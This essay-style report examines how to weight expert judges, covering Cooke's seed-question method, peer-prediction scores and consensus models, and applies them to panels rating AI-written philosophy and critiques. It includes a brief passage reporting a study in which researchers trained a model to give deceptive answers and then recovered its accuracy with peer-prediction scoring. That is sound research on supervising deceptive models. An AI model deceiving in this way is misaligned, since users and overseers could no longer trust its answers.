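Performance weights make sense only if some judges are better than others, not just luckier. To test this, Cooke and his co-authors randomly shuffled the answers to each seed question among a panel's members, creating imaginary experts who each had a mixture of the real experts' answers. If the real experts differed only by luck, their panel's scores should look like those of the shuffled panels.

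The researchers shuffled each of the 49 panels a thousand times. In 20 panels, the real average calibration score was higher than in at least 95% of the shuffled versions. Luck alone would produce two or three such panels. Cooke and colleagues still expect that luck could explain the differences in about a fifth of the panels.

This is good evidence that some experts consistently perform better than others across seed questions. But the test used only seed questions, so it can't show that these differences carry over to the questions an organiser cares about. The two sets of questions differ little when both ask for, say, infection rates in the same country. They would differ much more if an organiser scored philosophers on questions about survey results and used the scores to weight their opinions on personal identity.

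### Few seed questions and unstable weights

Most studies use about ten seed questions, which is few for telling good judges from bad ones. Cooke simulated a severely overconfident expert, whose 90% ranges contain the truth only 60% of the time. This expert has a 24% chance of getting a higher calibration score than a perfectly calibrated one with five seed questions, and a 14% chance with ten. Cooke originally recommended eight to ten questions. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 for a workshop of a day or more with up to 35 questions of interest, although they say this is based on experience, not experiments.

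A few answers can also change a score a lot. Hanea and Nane describe two experts who gave identical ranges for ten questions and differed in only four medians. The first expert's four medians were exactly right, but the model counts an exact hit as falling in the interval below the median. This expert therefore had too many true values in that interval and scored 0.39, while the other scored 0.83. Hanea and Nane regard both as well calibrated and advise organisers not to read much into differences between good scores. But the formula would still give the second expert about twice the weight of the first.

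The weights can therefore be unstable. Cooke recalculated them for the eight dispersion specialists whose errors Kallen and Cooke had found to be strongly correlated, leaving out one of the 23 seed questions each time. One specialist's weight ranged from 0.41 to 1, and another's from 0 to 0.59. The weights were even less stable in a 2018 study of ice sheets, where Cooke and colleagues calculated them from every possible selection of 13 of the 16 seed questions, 560 in all. Eight of the 20 experts received some weight at least once, and seven of those eight had a weight of 0 in some cases and 1 in others. Cooke and colleagues concede that their tests support the weighting method in general, and not any particular set of weights.

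Unstable weights do little harm if the experts who gain and lose weight are about equally good and give similar answers. Organisers can check this by removing one expert or one seed question at a time and recalculating the result. In an earlier ice-sheet study, where only two experts had any weight, Hanea and Nane found that removing either one barely changed the calibration score of the combined distribution.

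Removing a seed question can substantially change the combined distribution while hardly affecting its score. This happened with eight of the 16 seed questions in the Dutch rent study. Removing any one of the eight changed the distribution by about as much as the experts differed from each other. A client would have received a rather different forecast of rents and could not have used the scores to tell which version to trust.

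That study's 16 seed questions also provided fewer than 16 independent tests, because they covered office rents in the same four cities in each of four quarters. An expert who misjudges rents in Amsterdam in the first quarter is likely to misjudge them in the second, but the calibration formula treats the two mistakes as independent. An organiser who writes several seed questions about one topic will have the same problem.

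Colson and Cooke suggest that organisers can run the 80% test on their own panel, and may prefer equal weights if performance weights do better only on the questions used to set them.

### Performance weights within IDEA

An organiser can also combine IDEA's discussion with Cooke's weights. Hemming, Hanea and colleagues tried this with the Great Barrier Reef data in *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements*. They converted each person's range to 90% confidence and treated its ends as the 5% and 95% points. Only 23 of the 58 participants had a calibration score above 0.05.

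They then compared several ways of combining the answers in each group. Averaging the ends of the ranges, as in the original reef study, gave a median calibration score of 0.10. Averaging the full distributions with equal weights raised this to 0.36. When judges disagree, averaging the ends can give a narrow range that none of them accepts, while averaging the distributions gives a wide range that covers all their views.

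Performance weights then added little to calibration, and the median score with most versions was again 0.36. But the combined distributions were more informative, with median scores of about 1.6 to 1.7 for the better versions, compared with 1.14 for equal weights. Hemming and colleagues call the improvement modest and stress that it is not guaranteed in other cases. In some groups, the performance-weighted best estimates were less accurate than the median individual's.

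Even the modest gain may be overstated, because the researchers tested the weights on the same 13 questions they had used to set them. The larger gain came from averaging the judges' distributions instead of the ends of their ranges, and an organiser can do that without any seed questions.

If judges discuss the seed questions and the organiser scores their second answers, the scores partly measure what the judges learned from each other. A judge who knew little but listened to the right colleague could earn a high weight, then do badly on a question where that colleague was wrong. Scoring the private first answers avoids this, but it ignores how well judges learn from discussion, which matters if the weights are applied to second answers.

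### When accurate judges make the same mistakes

Cooke's model keeps judges separate, but it doesn't measure whether their errors are independent. Each calibration score depends only on one judge's answers and the true values. Suppose a third judge, C, has the same shares as A: one true value below the 5% point, four in the next interval and five in the next. A and C have the same calibration score, whether C was too low on the same five questions as A or on five different ones. If they were too low on the same questions, perhaps because they rely on the same textbook, C adds very little to the panel. But C still gets as much weight as A if their information scores are also equal.

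Judges can share errors without losing marks for it. In the dispersion panel, no specialist would be marked down just for being too low on the same eight questions as all the others, because a well-calibrated judge's median should be too low about half the time.

When several judges share a source, the weights can magnify its influence. Suppose A, C and a fourth judge, D, have equal scores, but A and C both learned the subject entirely from one textbook. The textbook then gets two thirds of the weight, although there are only two independent opinions. Hanea and Nane write that when an expert gets zero weight, other experts have usually already contributed the same knowledge. That may often be true, but the formula doesn't check for duplicates, because the cutoff depends only on calibration scores.

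The model limits the damage by taking a weighted average of the judges' distributions. If A and C give identical distributions, their weighted average is that same distribution, so their agreement doesn't make the panel more confident. A formula that treated their answers as independent evidence would narrow the range. For two equally accurate judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.55, it would understate the variance of their average by about a third.

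Correlated errors may also explain an odd result that Hanea and Nane describe. In a study with 13 seed questions, three experts achieved the highest possible calibration score of 0.93, but their combined judgments scored worse than any of them alone. Removing one of the three brought the combined score back to the level of the best experts. That expert's medians correlated at 0.55 with those of one of the other two. Hanea and Nane suspect that this correlation caused the low combined score, but they don't know what kind of correlation would have this effect, and 13 questions are too few to settle it.

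Some researchers have tried to model dependence between judges directly, using Bayesian methods that treat the judges' answers as data and calculate what someone should believe after seeing them. If two judges tend to err together, the second one's agreement counts for less. But Cooke and colleagues, discussing Wilson's research on the Delft data, report that very few experts showed large error correlations, so the extra complexity may not help most panels.

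The main difficulty is that these methods need a lot of information. Cooke and Goossens point out that a Bayesian has to specify in advance how the unknown quantities, the seed questions and all the experts' answers depend on one another. A panel of ten judges has 45 pairs. With ten seed questions, the correlation between two judges' errors has to exceed about 0.63 to differ significantly from zero at the 5% level. The dispersion specialists' average of 0.55 would not reach that threshold.

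Merrick, van Dorp and Singh developed a Bayesian method that estimates the dependence between experts from their answers. They applied it to a risk assessment of the Washington State Ferries, in which experts compared pairs of situations, and checked how much the results changed if they assumed the experts were independent. Such a method is attractive where true answers are scarce, because it can reveal that some judges' answers are more closely correlated than others'. However, it can't detect a mistake that every judge makes.

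## Scoring judges when there is no answer key

Few questions in philosophy could serve as seed questions in Cooke's classical model. An organiser who still wants to weight ten philosophers by skill has to score them on something else and assume that whoever does well on it also judges arguments well.

Hanea and Nane are wary of this assumption even in science. They say researchers don't yet know how well experts extrapolate to adjacent fields, and they want seed questions to have exactly the same format as the real ones. Every substitute for seed questions in philosophy departs from this advice to some degree.

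### Checkable questions close to philosophy

Some questions in philosophy do have answers. A proof checker can settle whether a formal argument is valid, and Locke's text can settle whether he tied personal identity to consciousness. Validity questions measure logical skill, and questions about texts measure careful reading. But a valid argument can have a false premise, and the teleporter dispute is mostly about premises. Questions about texts can also become the kind of memory test that Hanea and Nane advise against, because a specialist may know the passage by heart.

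Finding planted errors is closer to the panel's real task. The organiser collects 20 arguments on other topics and plants an error in ten of them, for example by making a key term change meaning halfway through. She counts how many of the ten errors each judge catches and how many of the ten unaltered arguments the judge wrongly faults. She needs both counts because a judge who objects to everything will catch every error.

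This test assumes the planted errors resemble those AI systems make, and that the unaltered arguments are free of similar flaws. It also covers only mistakes the organiser knows how to make. If philosophers in general overlook some kind of error, the organiser will probably not think to plant it.

Ten planted errors are also too few to rank judges reliably. A judge who catches 60% of such errors in the long run has about a one in six chance of catching at least eight of the ten. Cooke's model has a version for questions with a fixed set of answers, but Hanea and Nane note that it needs many more seed questions than the usual version.

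### Predicting what other philosophers will think

Judges could instead predict something that the organiser will soon find out, such as which objections outside specialists will raise or how the panel will rate the argument after discussion. When predicting ratings, they can give 5%, 50% and 95% points, which the organiser can score with Cooke's formulas.

Predicting specialists' objections is a better test of a judge than predicting ratings. A judge who expects specialists to object to the word "survive" has probably noticed the problem herself, although she gets no credit for an original objection that no specialist raises. Predicting ratings mainly tests how well a judge knows her colleagues. If fluent prose misleads the panel into giving a high rating, the judge who predicted a high rating scores best, though she may have predicted it because the prose misled her too. A judge who predicts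 her own panel's rating could also argue for that rating, so the organiser should ask her to predict a different panel's.

Philosophers do not seem to know their profession's views very well. *What Do Philosophers Believe?* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2013) surveyed professional philosophers on 30 central questions and also asked for predictions of the results. The philosophers' average prediction was off by 20% or more on many questions, according to PhilPapers, the philosophy database behind the survey. Some judges may predict much better than others, but showing that they also judge arguments better would take a separate study.

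### Rating the same argument twice

An organiser can also test judges without an answer key by showing them the same argument again a few weeks later, reworded and with its premises reordered. If a judge gives it 70 the first time and 40 the second, at least one rating is wrong.

There is some evidence that people who give the same answers when retested know more. The anthropologist James Boster asked Aguaruna informants to identify manioc plants in a garden, then repeated the test. Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, report that the informants who agreed most with the group on the first test changed their answers least on the second.

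But a retest reveals only errors that change between occasions. Suppose a judge's error variance is 400, of which 300 comes from stable biases and 100 from passing influences such as mood or word order. The difference between her two ratings reflects only the 100. A judge who always overrates fluent arguments by the same amount would look consistent, as would one who rates every argument 50. A change can also be an improvement, for example if the new wording makes it easier to see that "survive" has two meanings. Large unexplained changes are therefore a good reason to trust a judge less, but stable ratings are only weak evidence that she is accurate.

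### The surprisingly popular answer

Other methods score judges' answers against each other. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, ask people to give their own answer and to predict how many others will give each answer. The method then selects the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

For example, when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, most people wrongly say yes and expect nearly everyone to agree. People who know the capital is Harrisburg say no, but expect to be outnumbered. The average prediction for the "yes" vote is therefore very high, and the actual vote falls short of it, which makes "no" surprisingly popular.

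Suppose eight of the ten philosophers say that the teleporter argument succeeds, and predict that 95% of the panel will say so. The other two say that it fails because they have noticed the equivocation, but they know that it is easy to miss, so they predict that 85% of the panel will say the argument succeeds. The average prediction is 93%, but only 80% of the panel says that it succeeds. "Fails" gets 20% of the votes when the panel predicted 7%, so it is the surprisingly popular answer, and the method selects it correctly even though only two judges chose it.

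Prelec's earlier Bayesian truth serum (2004) turns the same comparison into a score for each judge. A judge earns points for accurate predictions of the vote, and for her own answer she earns

ln(actual share/predicted share).

In the example, the two dissenters each score ln(0.20/0.07), or about 1.05, and the others each score ln(0.80/0.93), or about −0.15. The full formula uses geometric averages of the predictions, which changes the numbers slightly. Under the method's assumptions, judges do best by answering honestly if the others do too.

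Prelec and colleagues tested the surprisingly popular rule on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. The rule made 21% fewer errors than majority voting overall, 48% fewer on capitals and 14% fewer on general knowledge.

The art questions show that the surprisingly popular rule can correct for a shared source. Art professionals know that expensive works are rare, so each of them leans towards a low price, and a majority vote counts this one consideration many times. When a work was worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of pricing it above $30,000, but the majority did so only 10% of the time. The rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a high price from 50% to about 25%. This works because the judges know what they have in common and take it into account in their predictions.

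All 490 questions had known answers. Prelec and colleagues think the rule also suits claims that nobody can verify, such as what would have happened if history had gone differently. But their proof assumes an unlimited number of judges who know how likely each piece of evidence is under each possible answer. It also assumes that the judges' private evidence is independent once the true answer is fixed. They accept that the answer that best fits the available evidence can still be wrong if that evidence is misleading.

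The table shows what can happen when these assumptions fail. In the last two rows, the argument no longer contains an equivocation, and the judges disagree only about whether survival requires a continuing body.

| Situation | Actual share saying the argument succeeds | Predicted share | Surprisingly popular answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two judges notice the equivocation and know it is easy to miss | 80% | 93% | Fails (correct) |
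| Nobody notices the equivocation | 100% | 95% | Succeeds (wrong) |
| Six judges think survival requires a body, and the panel overestimates their number | 60% | 75% | Fails |
| Six judges think survival requires a body, and the panel underestimates their number | 60% | 45% | Succeeds |

If every judge makes the same mistake, the rule accepts it. If the judges belong to two schools, the result depends on whether they overestimate or underestimate each school's size, which has nothing to do with who is right. The prediction errors in those two rows are 15 percentage points, and the PhilPapers survey found larger errors on many questions.

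### Inferring competence from agreement

Cultural consensus theory estimates how much each person knows from how often they agree with others. Gatewood and Cameron, in *Consensus Analysis and Subcultural Variation*, give the example of a teacher who has lost the answer key to a multiple-choice test. Students who know an answer choose the same option, while the answers of those who guess are spread across the options, so the students who agree most with the others probably know the most.

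Romney and colleagues worked out the mathematics. Let D be the probability that a judge knows the answer to a question, and suppose she guesses if she doesn't. On true-or-false questions, two judges always agree if both know the answer, and otherwise agree half the time:

agreement rate = D₁D₂ + (1 − D₁D₂)/2.

Rearranging this gives D₁D₂ = 2 × agreement rate − 1. Suppose judges A and B agree on 86% of questions, A and C on 77%, and B and C on 74%. The three products are then 0.72, 0.54 and 0.48, and A's competence is

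√(0.72 × 0.54/0.48) = 0.9.

The same calculation gives 0.8 for B and 0.6 for C. The organiser has ranked all three without knowing a single answer.

The model assumes that one answer key applies to everyone, that judges answer independently given that key, and that all questions are equally difficult. Shared mistakes violate the second assumption. Suppose B and C had the same teacher and are both wrong on 7% of the questions, instead of the 2% expected by chance. They now agree on 84% of questions. Each judge gets as many questions right as before, but B's estimated competence rises to 0.95 and A's falls to 0.76, so A, the best judge, drops to second place.

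Gatewood and Cameron say that researchers can secure independence while collecting the data. That provides separation, but not source independence.

The first assumption fails if people belong to two schools of thought. Researchers check for this by dividing the largest eigenvalue by the second largest, which compares the strongest pattern of agreement in the data with the second strongest. Gatewood and Cameron take a ratio below about 3.5 as a sign that people may not share one answer key.

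Gatewood and Cameron applied the check to a survey in which 277 residents of the Turks and Caicos Islands rated 119 statements about tourism. The full sample passed with a ratio of 4.5, although other measures suggested that the consensus was weak. When they analysed the islands separately, they found a consensus in three groups but none among the 40 people from North and Middle Caicos. In the full-sample analysis, these 40 people had an average score of 0.22, compared with 0.53 to 0.60 in the other groups. Gatewood and Cameron treat the score as a measure of how typical someone's answers are, rather than of competence, which would imply that these 40 people know little about tourism. A philosopher from a minority school could also get a low score because her answers are atypical, however good her arguments are.

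The check can also give false alarms. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) applies it, with a threshold of 3, to the data used to test the surprisingly popular rule. Four of the eight datasets fell below it, including two about state capitals, which certainly have only one answer key.

Gürkan and Suchow's *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (2023) allows for several "ground truths" when subgroups hold incompatible views. This makes sense for topics such as how people perceive leadership, where the group's consensus defines the right answer. On the teleporter question, an organiser could use it to find that her panel contains two schools, but not to find which is right.

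### How far can peer scores go?

There is good evidence that agreement can identify skilled forecasters. In *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction*, Wang, Liu and Chen (2019) scored people only against each other's forecasts, then combined the top scorers' forecasts. Across 14 datasets, this was more accurate than four other methods that also used no known outcomes.

However, they assume, much as cultural consensus theory does, that the questions are similar and that people's errors are independent given the truth. The majority was right on more than half of the questions in every dataset, so agreeing with others was usually a sign of accuracy. Nobody knows whether the same is true of philosophers judging AI-written positions. The method also keeps the top tenth of forecasters but never fewer than ten, so it would keep everyone on a panel of ten.

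Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use a similar idea to train AI models. An answer scores well if it helps another model predict what other participants will answer. In one experiment, they trained a model to give deceptive answers, then used these scores to restore most of its lost accuracy.

Their basic proof assumes that everyone starts with the same expectations about how answers are related. They call this assumption unrealistic and the biggest barrier to using the method in practice. They prove that a large and diverse enough pool of participants can make up for differences in expectations. But even with modest differences and only two possible answers, their formula can require more than 600 participants to guarantee that nobody gains much by lying. The guarantee covers honesty, not accuracy, so judges who honestly report a mistake they all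 share still satisfy it.

### Shulman's proposal

Another approach is to look for good ways of reasoning instead of good judges. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the researcher Carl Shulman said he expects advanced AI to give useful advice even in fields without a robust consensus, including philosophy. In *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026), the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog described Shulman's proposal for getting such advice.

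Developers would train several superintelligent AI systems to reason in different ways. One might put more weight on intuitions about particular cases, and another might prefer simple theories. The developers would test the systems on questions with checkable answers, in areas such as mathematics, physical science and forecasting. They would then put philosophical questions to the systems that did best and trust their answers.

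This relies on the same assumption as seed questions do, that success on checkable questions carries over to the others. Shulman's version has a clear advantage, because developers could test each system on thousands of questions, while a philosopher has time for perhaps 20. Testing on that many would nearly eliminate luck from the scores, but it wouldn't show that the assumption holds for philosophy.

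The main objection, from Bentham's Bulldog, is that getting some philosophical questions right may depend on starting with the right intuitions. Suppose two systems have equally good records in mathematics and forecasting. One starts from the intuition that a person is a particular body, and the other from the intuition that a person is a continuing stream of memories and plans. Both reason flawlessly, but they reach opposite conclusions about whether someone survives the teleporter. We can't use their records to decide which to believe, because neither intuition affected how well they did in mathematics or forecasting.

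Bentham's Bulldog replies that the training might also produce more accurate intuitions, since many human intuitions go wrong through known biases, such as failing to grasp how large a problem is. This is plausible for errors of scale, which arithmetic can expose, but less convincing for the teleporter, where nobody has shown that either intuition comes from a bias. Another suggestion is to combine the views of several of the best systems. That helps if their errors differ, but systems selected with the same test may well share them.

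Bentham's Bulldog also argues that if this method fails, it is hard to see what could assure us that an AI had the right answers. That may be true, but the best available method can still be unreliable.

The objection is much weaker when a panel judges arguments instead of conclusions. Someone who thinks people are bodies and someone who thinks they are streams of memories can both notice that "survive" has changed its meaning partway through an argument. People who are good at finding planted equivocations may therefore also be good at finding real ones, even if this skill doesn't show whose view of personal identity is correct.

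An organiser can partly test whether judges' skill on checkable tasks carries over to questions she can't check. She can give them two kinds of checkable task, such as finding planted equivocations and finding planted gaps in reasoning. If the judges who do well at one are no better than the rest at the other, she has little reason to expect their skill to carry over to the questions she can't check.

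### When equal weights are safer

Hanea and Nane favour performance weights when the aim is to measure uncertainty, but they say that equal weights often do well for single best estimates. A rating of an argument is usually a single best estimate.

Badly chosen weights can make the average much less accurate. In the earlier example, ten judges had an error variance of 400 and a correlation of 0.3, and their equally weighted average had a variance of 148. Suppose the organiser gives all the weight to the two judges who found the most planted errors, but they are no better than the others at judging the teleporter argument. The variance rises to 260. Her choice would beat equal weighting only if the two had an error variance about half that of the other judges or less, and she can't tell with any confidence from ten planted errors whether they do.

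Equal weights are therefore safer when the test differs from the panel's real task, or when dropping one or two test questions changes which judges score highest. They are also safer when the scores are based only on agreement between judges, unless the organiser has good reason to think the judges' errors are independent. Unequal weights are easier to defend for a narrow question, such as whether the argument equivocates, if the judges have taken a long test on planted equivocations and the same people did well on both halves.

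A test can still help choose the panel. An organiser could set a cutoff in advance, turn away candidates who miss most of the planted errors or fault most of the sound arguments, and weight the remaining judges equally. Equal weighting gives more influence to schools of thought with more judges on the panel. If seven of the ten judges hold that survival requires a continuing body, that view has 70% of the weight, so the organiser should also report each school's ratings separately.

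## Panels that have already judged philosophical questions and arguments

Real panels have done work similar to that of the ten imaginary philosophers in the teleporter case. The closest precedent is the dataset that Cooper and colleagues built to measure how well AI systems reason about conceptual questions. It pairs short texts that defend a position with critiques of them, on subjects such as ethics, decision theory, the philosophy of mind and politics. Human raters scored 951 critiques, 478 of them written by language models. Only 68 of the positions were mainly AI-written, so the dataset provides more evidence about judging AI-written critiques than about judging AI-written positions.

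Most of the ratings also come from one judge, Emery Cooper, who rated 946 of the critiques. Five other people contributed 512 ratings between them, so at least 439 critiques have only one rating.

### How the raters scored a critique

Raters score each critique from 0 to 1 on several dimensions. Centrality is how much the position would be weakened if the claims under attack were false. Strength is how far the critique refutes those claims. Correctness is the share of the critique that is true, and clarity is how well a careful reader can determine what it means. Raters also record irrelevant material and whether the critique sticks to a single issue, then give an overall score.

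Suppose a position holds that X and Y each have an independent 50% chance of being true, and that either would be enough to make Z true. A critique that attacks only X has a centrality of about a third, because Z's chance of being true would fall from 75% to 50% if X were false. Multiplying centrality by strength gives the proportion of the position that the critique refutes, and raters start from this product when choosing the overall score.

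One example is a position on the gap between "is" and "ought", the idea that purely descriptive premises can't establish what anyone ought to do. Its short argument is meant to bridge the gap: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline; all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true; therefore, Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Another is that the moral claim is in the second premise, since that premise implies that we ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks we ought to do. Three raters scored both critiques.

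| | "The first premise contains an ought" | "The second premise makes a moral claim" |
|---|---|---|
| Centrality | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |
| Strength | 0.00, 0.00, 0.10 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |
| Correctness | 0.20, 0.00, 0.00 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |
| Clarity | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.90, 1.00, 1.00 |
| Overall | 0.00, 0.00, 0.05 | 0.95, 1.00, 1.00 |

The first critique fails because the premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes, and anyone can report a moral belief without making a moral claim. This is easy to miss on a quick reading. Claude Opus 4, an AI model from 2025, gave the critique an overall score of 0.9.

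When a position is ambiguous, raters mainly judge a critique against the plausible reading on which it does worst. This stops critics from winning by misreading, but it also rewards vague positions. In the teleporter case, the complaint about "survive" would lose much of its score if the text could plausibly be read as using the word in one sense throughout. To discourage vague AI prose, a panel would also have to score the clarity of the position. Cooper and colleagues' raters scored clarity only for critiques.

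### The rating test

Cooper and colleagues measured agreement between raters on a random subset of 52 critiques of 19 positions. Four raters scored all of them, a fifth scored the first 43 and a sixth the first 23. Nobody saw anyone else's scores at this stage. The raters then met twice, for seven to eight hours in total, had some further discussion in writing, and updated their scores. They were told to change a score only for reasons to do with the arguments themselves, not merely because others disagreed.

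The procedure resembles the IDEA protocol, in which experts give two estimates with a discussion in between, although Cooper and colleagues don't describe the second scores as private. The meetings took eight or nine minutes per critique, about as long as the initial rating of a short critique.

They measured disagreement as a distance between two sets of scores, where 0 means the scores are identical. Half of the distance is the difference in overall scores. The other half is a weighted average of the differences on the other dimensions, with the most weight on the product of centrality and strength. The table gives the range of the raters' average distances from the group's average final rating.

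| | The 23 critiques that all six rated | All 52 critiques |
|---|---|---|
| First ratings | 0.064 to 0.149 | 0.081 to 0.127 |
| Final ratings | 0.044 to 0.065 | 0.058 to 0.069 |

The raters' first ratings were fairly close to the group's average after discussion, and their final ratings were closer. Because that average is not a true answer, the smaller final distances show convergence, not necessarily greater accuracy. The distances of the first ratings are more useful because they show how well one person's private judgment predicts the outcome of a discussion.

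Cooper rechecked most of her own scores before the discussion, with the best AI judges' verdicts to check against. Her distance from the final average fell from 0.123 to 0.077, so most of her movement towards the group came before she had heard from it. She thought the second look helped much more than the AI verdicts did. If so, careful rereading could be a quicker alternative to a long meeting, although Dalkey's students gained nothing from answering twice. But this is only one person's result, and her own scores form part of the final average. She had also seen the AI verdicts, so her rechecked scores were independent of the other raters' scores but not of those verdicts.

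Four of the six raters co-wrote the paper, and the other two are thanked in its acknowledgements for helpful discussions as well as ratings, so the six may have shared many influences. Some also had a stake in the material, since the positions include a blog post by Caspar Oesterheld, one of the raters, and the team wrote some of the critiques. Cooper and colleagues accept that other raters might have produced different results.

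Hiding the source of each critique didn't fully solve this problem. The rating form left out the source, except in some early ratings, but Cooper and colleagues admit that it was often obvious when a language model had written a critique. The long critiques they wrote themselves also had a distinctive style, and almost always scored well. Those critiques may well have deserved their high scores, but raters who recognise a colleague's writing are no longer judging only the argument.

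The dataset can't show how good AI critics are in general either. The team picked many of the AI-written critiques because the best AI judges disagreed about them or rated them highly, then selected by hand for variety and interest.

The best AI judge in the paper was GPT-5, whose scores differed from the final ratings by an average of 0.169 across all 52 critiques. Every human rater's first scores were closer. The paper is dated September 2025 but was not posted until July 2026, and much stronger models have come out since GPT-5, so these scores are out of date. Cooper and colleagues already thought that the top models were getting close to expert performance.

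### What the raters disagreed about

Most large disagreements in the rating test arose because raters read a text differently or disagreed about how much detail a critique needs before it refutes anything. Differences over correctness often came from careless estimates of how much of a critique was true, and the raters settled them easily. Discussion reduced the vast majority of large disagreements to a gap of at most 0.3 between any two raters.

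Three disagreements stayed large. In one, raters kept finding each other's interpretations implausible. Another was over a critique of the claim that poverty doesn't reduce people's freedom, since only active interference by others can do that. The critique was that it would be odd to call someone unfree to walk if their government removed their legs at birth, but not if they were born without legs. Four raters gave this a centrality of 1.00, but their strength scores ranged from 0.30 to 0.83. They agreed on what the example was meant to show but not on whether it was convincing.

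The third critique was of a proposal to make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, if necessary by relocating households. Its objection was that people have a right to choose where and with whom they live. The four raters gave it overall scores of 0.13, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.70. The average was 0.42, but one rater scored it much lower and another much higher. The question was whether anyone who proposed forced relocation must already have considered this objection, in which case the critique tells them little.

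Raters disagreed about how much credit to give when an AI-written critique made a correct point but then added an explanation that suggested a misunderstanding of it. A philosophy panel will face the same choice with AI-written positions, so it would help to decide beforehand whether to judge the argument as written or the best argument a reader can extract from the text.

Scores in the middle of the scale were also imprecise. Between about 0.2 and 0.8, raters who differed by less than 0.3 sometimes found no concrete reason for the difference, but they usually found one when one rater gave 0.01 and another gave 0.1. If this holds for other panels, two philosophers who rate the teleporter argument at 50 and 70 may not disagree about anything.

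Disagreements about conclusions caused much less trouble than differences of interpretation. In the rating test, raters who held opposite views on whether a critique's conclusion was correct still largely agreed on its strength. The scoring rules probably help, because a rater imagines finding the position convincing and judges how far the critique should reduce that confidence, which people on both sides of a debate can do. Having the position in writing also helps, because raters know exactly what the critique has to refute.

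This is encouraging for anyone who wants a panel to judge arguments, but no group rated bare conclusions under the same procedure, so there is no direct comparison. The separation also fails in some cases. If a position depends entirely on the existence of God and a critique simply denies that God exists, a rater can't score the critique without taking a side. The example about legs comes close to this, since people's intuitions about such cases often follow their views on the conclusion.

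### A Delphi panel on critical thinking

A much larger panel worked on a conceptual question in the 1980s. Facione (1990), in *Critical Thinking*, describes a Delphi study he ran for a committee of the American Philosophical Association. The committee wanted to know how teachers could assess critical thinking, and the panel decided it first had to define the term. Of the panel's 46 members, 52% worked mainly in philosophy and most of the others in education or the social sciences.

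The study ran in six rounds from February 1988 to November 1989. The first two settled who would take part and what the panel would assume. In the third, each panellist listed the operations they considered central to critical thinking, before seeing anyone else's list. Facione combined the lists, and the panel commented on his synthesis in the fourth round and on revised definitions in the fifth. In the sixth, panellists commented on a draft of the final report. Between rounds they read summaries and direct quotations without names. Facione did not treat the process as a vote, and ended it when he judged there was enough agreement to publish.

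More than 95% of the panel counted analysis, evaluation and inference as central skills, and about 87% said the same of interpretation, explanation and self-regulation.

The panel never agreed on whether critical thinking also includes attitudes such as open-mindedness and honesty about one's own biases. Of those who gave an opinion, 61% thought these attitudes were part of the term's meaning. Another 30% thought the term refers only to a way of making judgments, so a skilled debater who uses that skill to deceive people is still a critical thinker. Facione put the issue to the panel in several ways and circulated the arguments on both sides, but the two camps became "more strident and entrenched".

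Delphi feedback evidently doesn't always produce conformity, even over many months. These panellists exchanged reasons, and many had published on the subject, so they may have been less likely to change their minds than students guessing at almanac facts.

When Facione asked instead what good critical thinkers are like, 83% accepted the list of attitudes. The two camps apparently shared much the same ideal and disagreed mostly about how to use a term. A panel on the teleporter might similarly split over whether the passenger survives but agree that the argument assumes survival requires a continuing body. Their agreement about that assumption would be worth knowing, as long as nobody reports it as agreement about survival.

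The study also shows how much a facilitator can influence a panel. Facione, who had published on critical thinking, labelled the three second-round questions with their current status, such as "close to consensus", so panellists knew how near agreement was before they answered. He attributed one opinion to the incoming chair of the association's committee, whom colleagues could presumably identify. When one panellist wrote a letter arguing that testing critical thinking was a mistake, Facione circulated long extracts but told the others they needn't reply if they didn't share the concern. Silence therefore counted in favour of going ahead, and many people were silent in the early rounds (about 19 of 26 answered the first, and 23 of 51 answered the second).

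Some of the findings sound more widely shared than they were. One is that the panel rejected the "mistaken notion" that critical thinking has an ethical component, which would mean that someone who reasons well for immoral ends isn't a critical thinker, but only 52% rejected this and 17% supported it. Only one of the 46 panelists asked to be listed as a participant who didn't support the report, but Facione warns readers not to assume that the rest agreed with every finding.

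Consensus on a definition of critical thinking is useful even if no definition is uniquely correct, because teachers and test designers benefit from using the term in the same way. Agreement among ten philosophers that a teleporter's passenger survives has no such benefit, because it doesn't help if the passenger actually dies.

### Competitions for AI-written philosophy

In 2026 the philosophers Zachary Goodsell and Elliott Thornley organised the first AI Philosophy Competition. According to *A Request from an AI* (Weinberg, 2026), they want to measure AI's philosophical abilities in a way that other philosophers can follow. Entrants could submit up to three original essays on any philosophical topic by 31 October. AI had to generate most of each essay, but humans could give some guidance. The committee includes David Chalmers, John Hawthorne, Hilary Greaves and at least nine other philosophers,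 and the results are due at the end of January 2027.

In their announcement, the organisers did not say whether the judges would score the essays separately before discussing them, or how the judges would combine their views. If the judges do score separately, publishing each judge's first scores would make the result more informative.

A winning essay will show AI's best work, or at least the work this committee likes best, but not the typical quality of AI-written essays. Leiter Reports' *AI Philosophy Competition* describes the judges as good but skewed towards fairly technical areas of philosophy, where language models might be expected to do better. A strong result in formal epistemology, which studies belief with mathematical tools, would be weak evidence of how well AI handles personal identity.

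Each entry also needs a report on how the entrant produced the essay, which is valuable because "AI-written" covers everything from a single prompt to weeks of human selection and correction. Weinberg quotes a note in which an AI agent calling itself Clips named the model behind its own essay and said that the text came from a single session with no premises supplied by a human. Clips could not enter, because the rules require a human to submit each essay and handle correspondence. Outsiders would have trouble verifying such a note, and reading it before the essay might make judges more or less generous.

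The judges also know that every essay is mainly the work of AI, so the competition can't show whether they would rate the same text differently if they thought a human had written it. The Marc Sanders Foundation plans a one-time prize in the philosophy of mind for 2027 that comes closer to testing this (Weinberg 2026, *Sanders Foundation Adds New Prize for 2027*). Entrants can choose whether to use AI, but they must remove anything that reveals who they are, whether AI helped them, or which model they used. Judges may still recognise AI prose, as Cooper and colleagues' raters often did.

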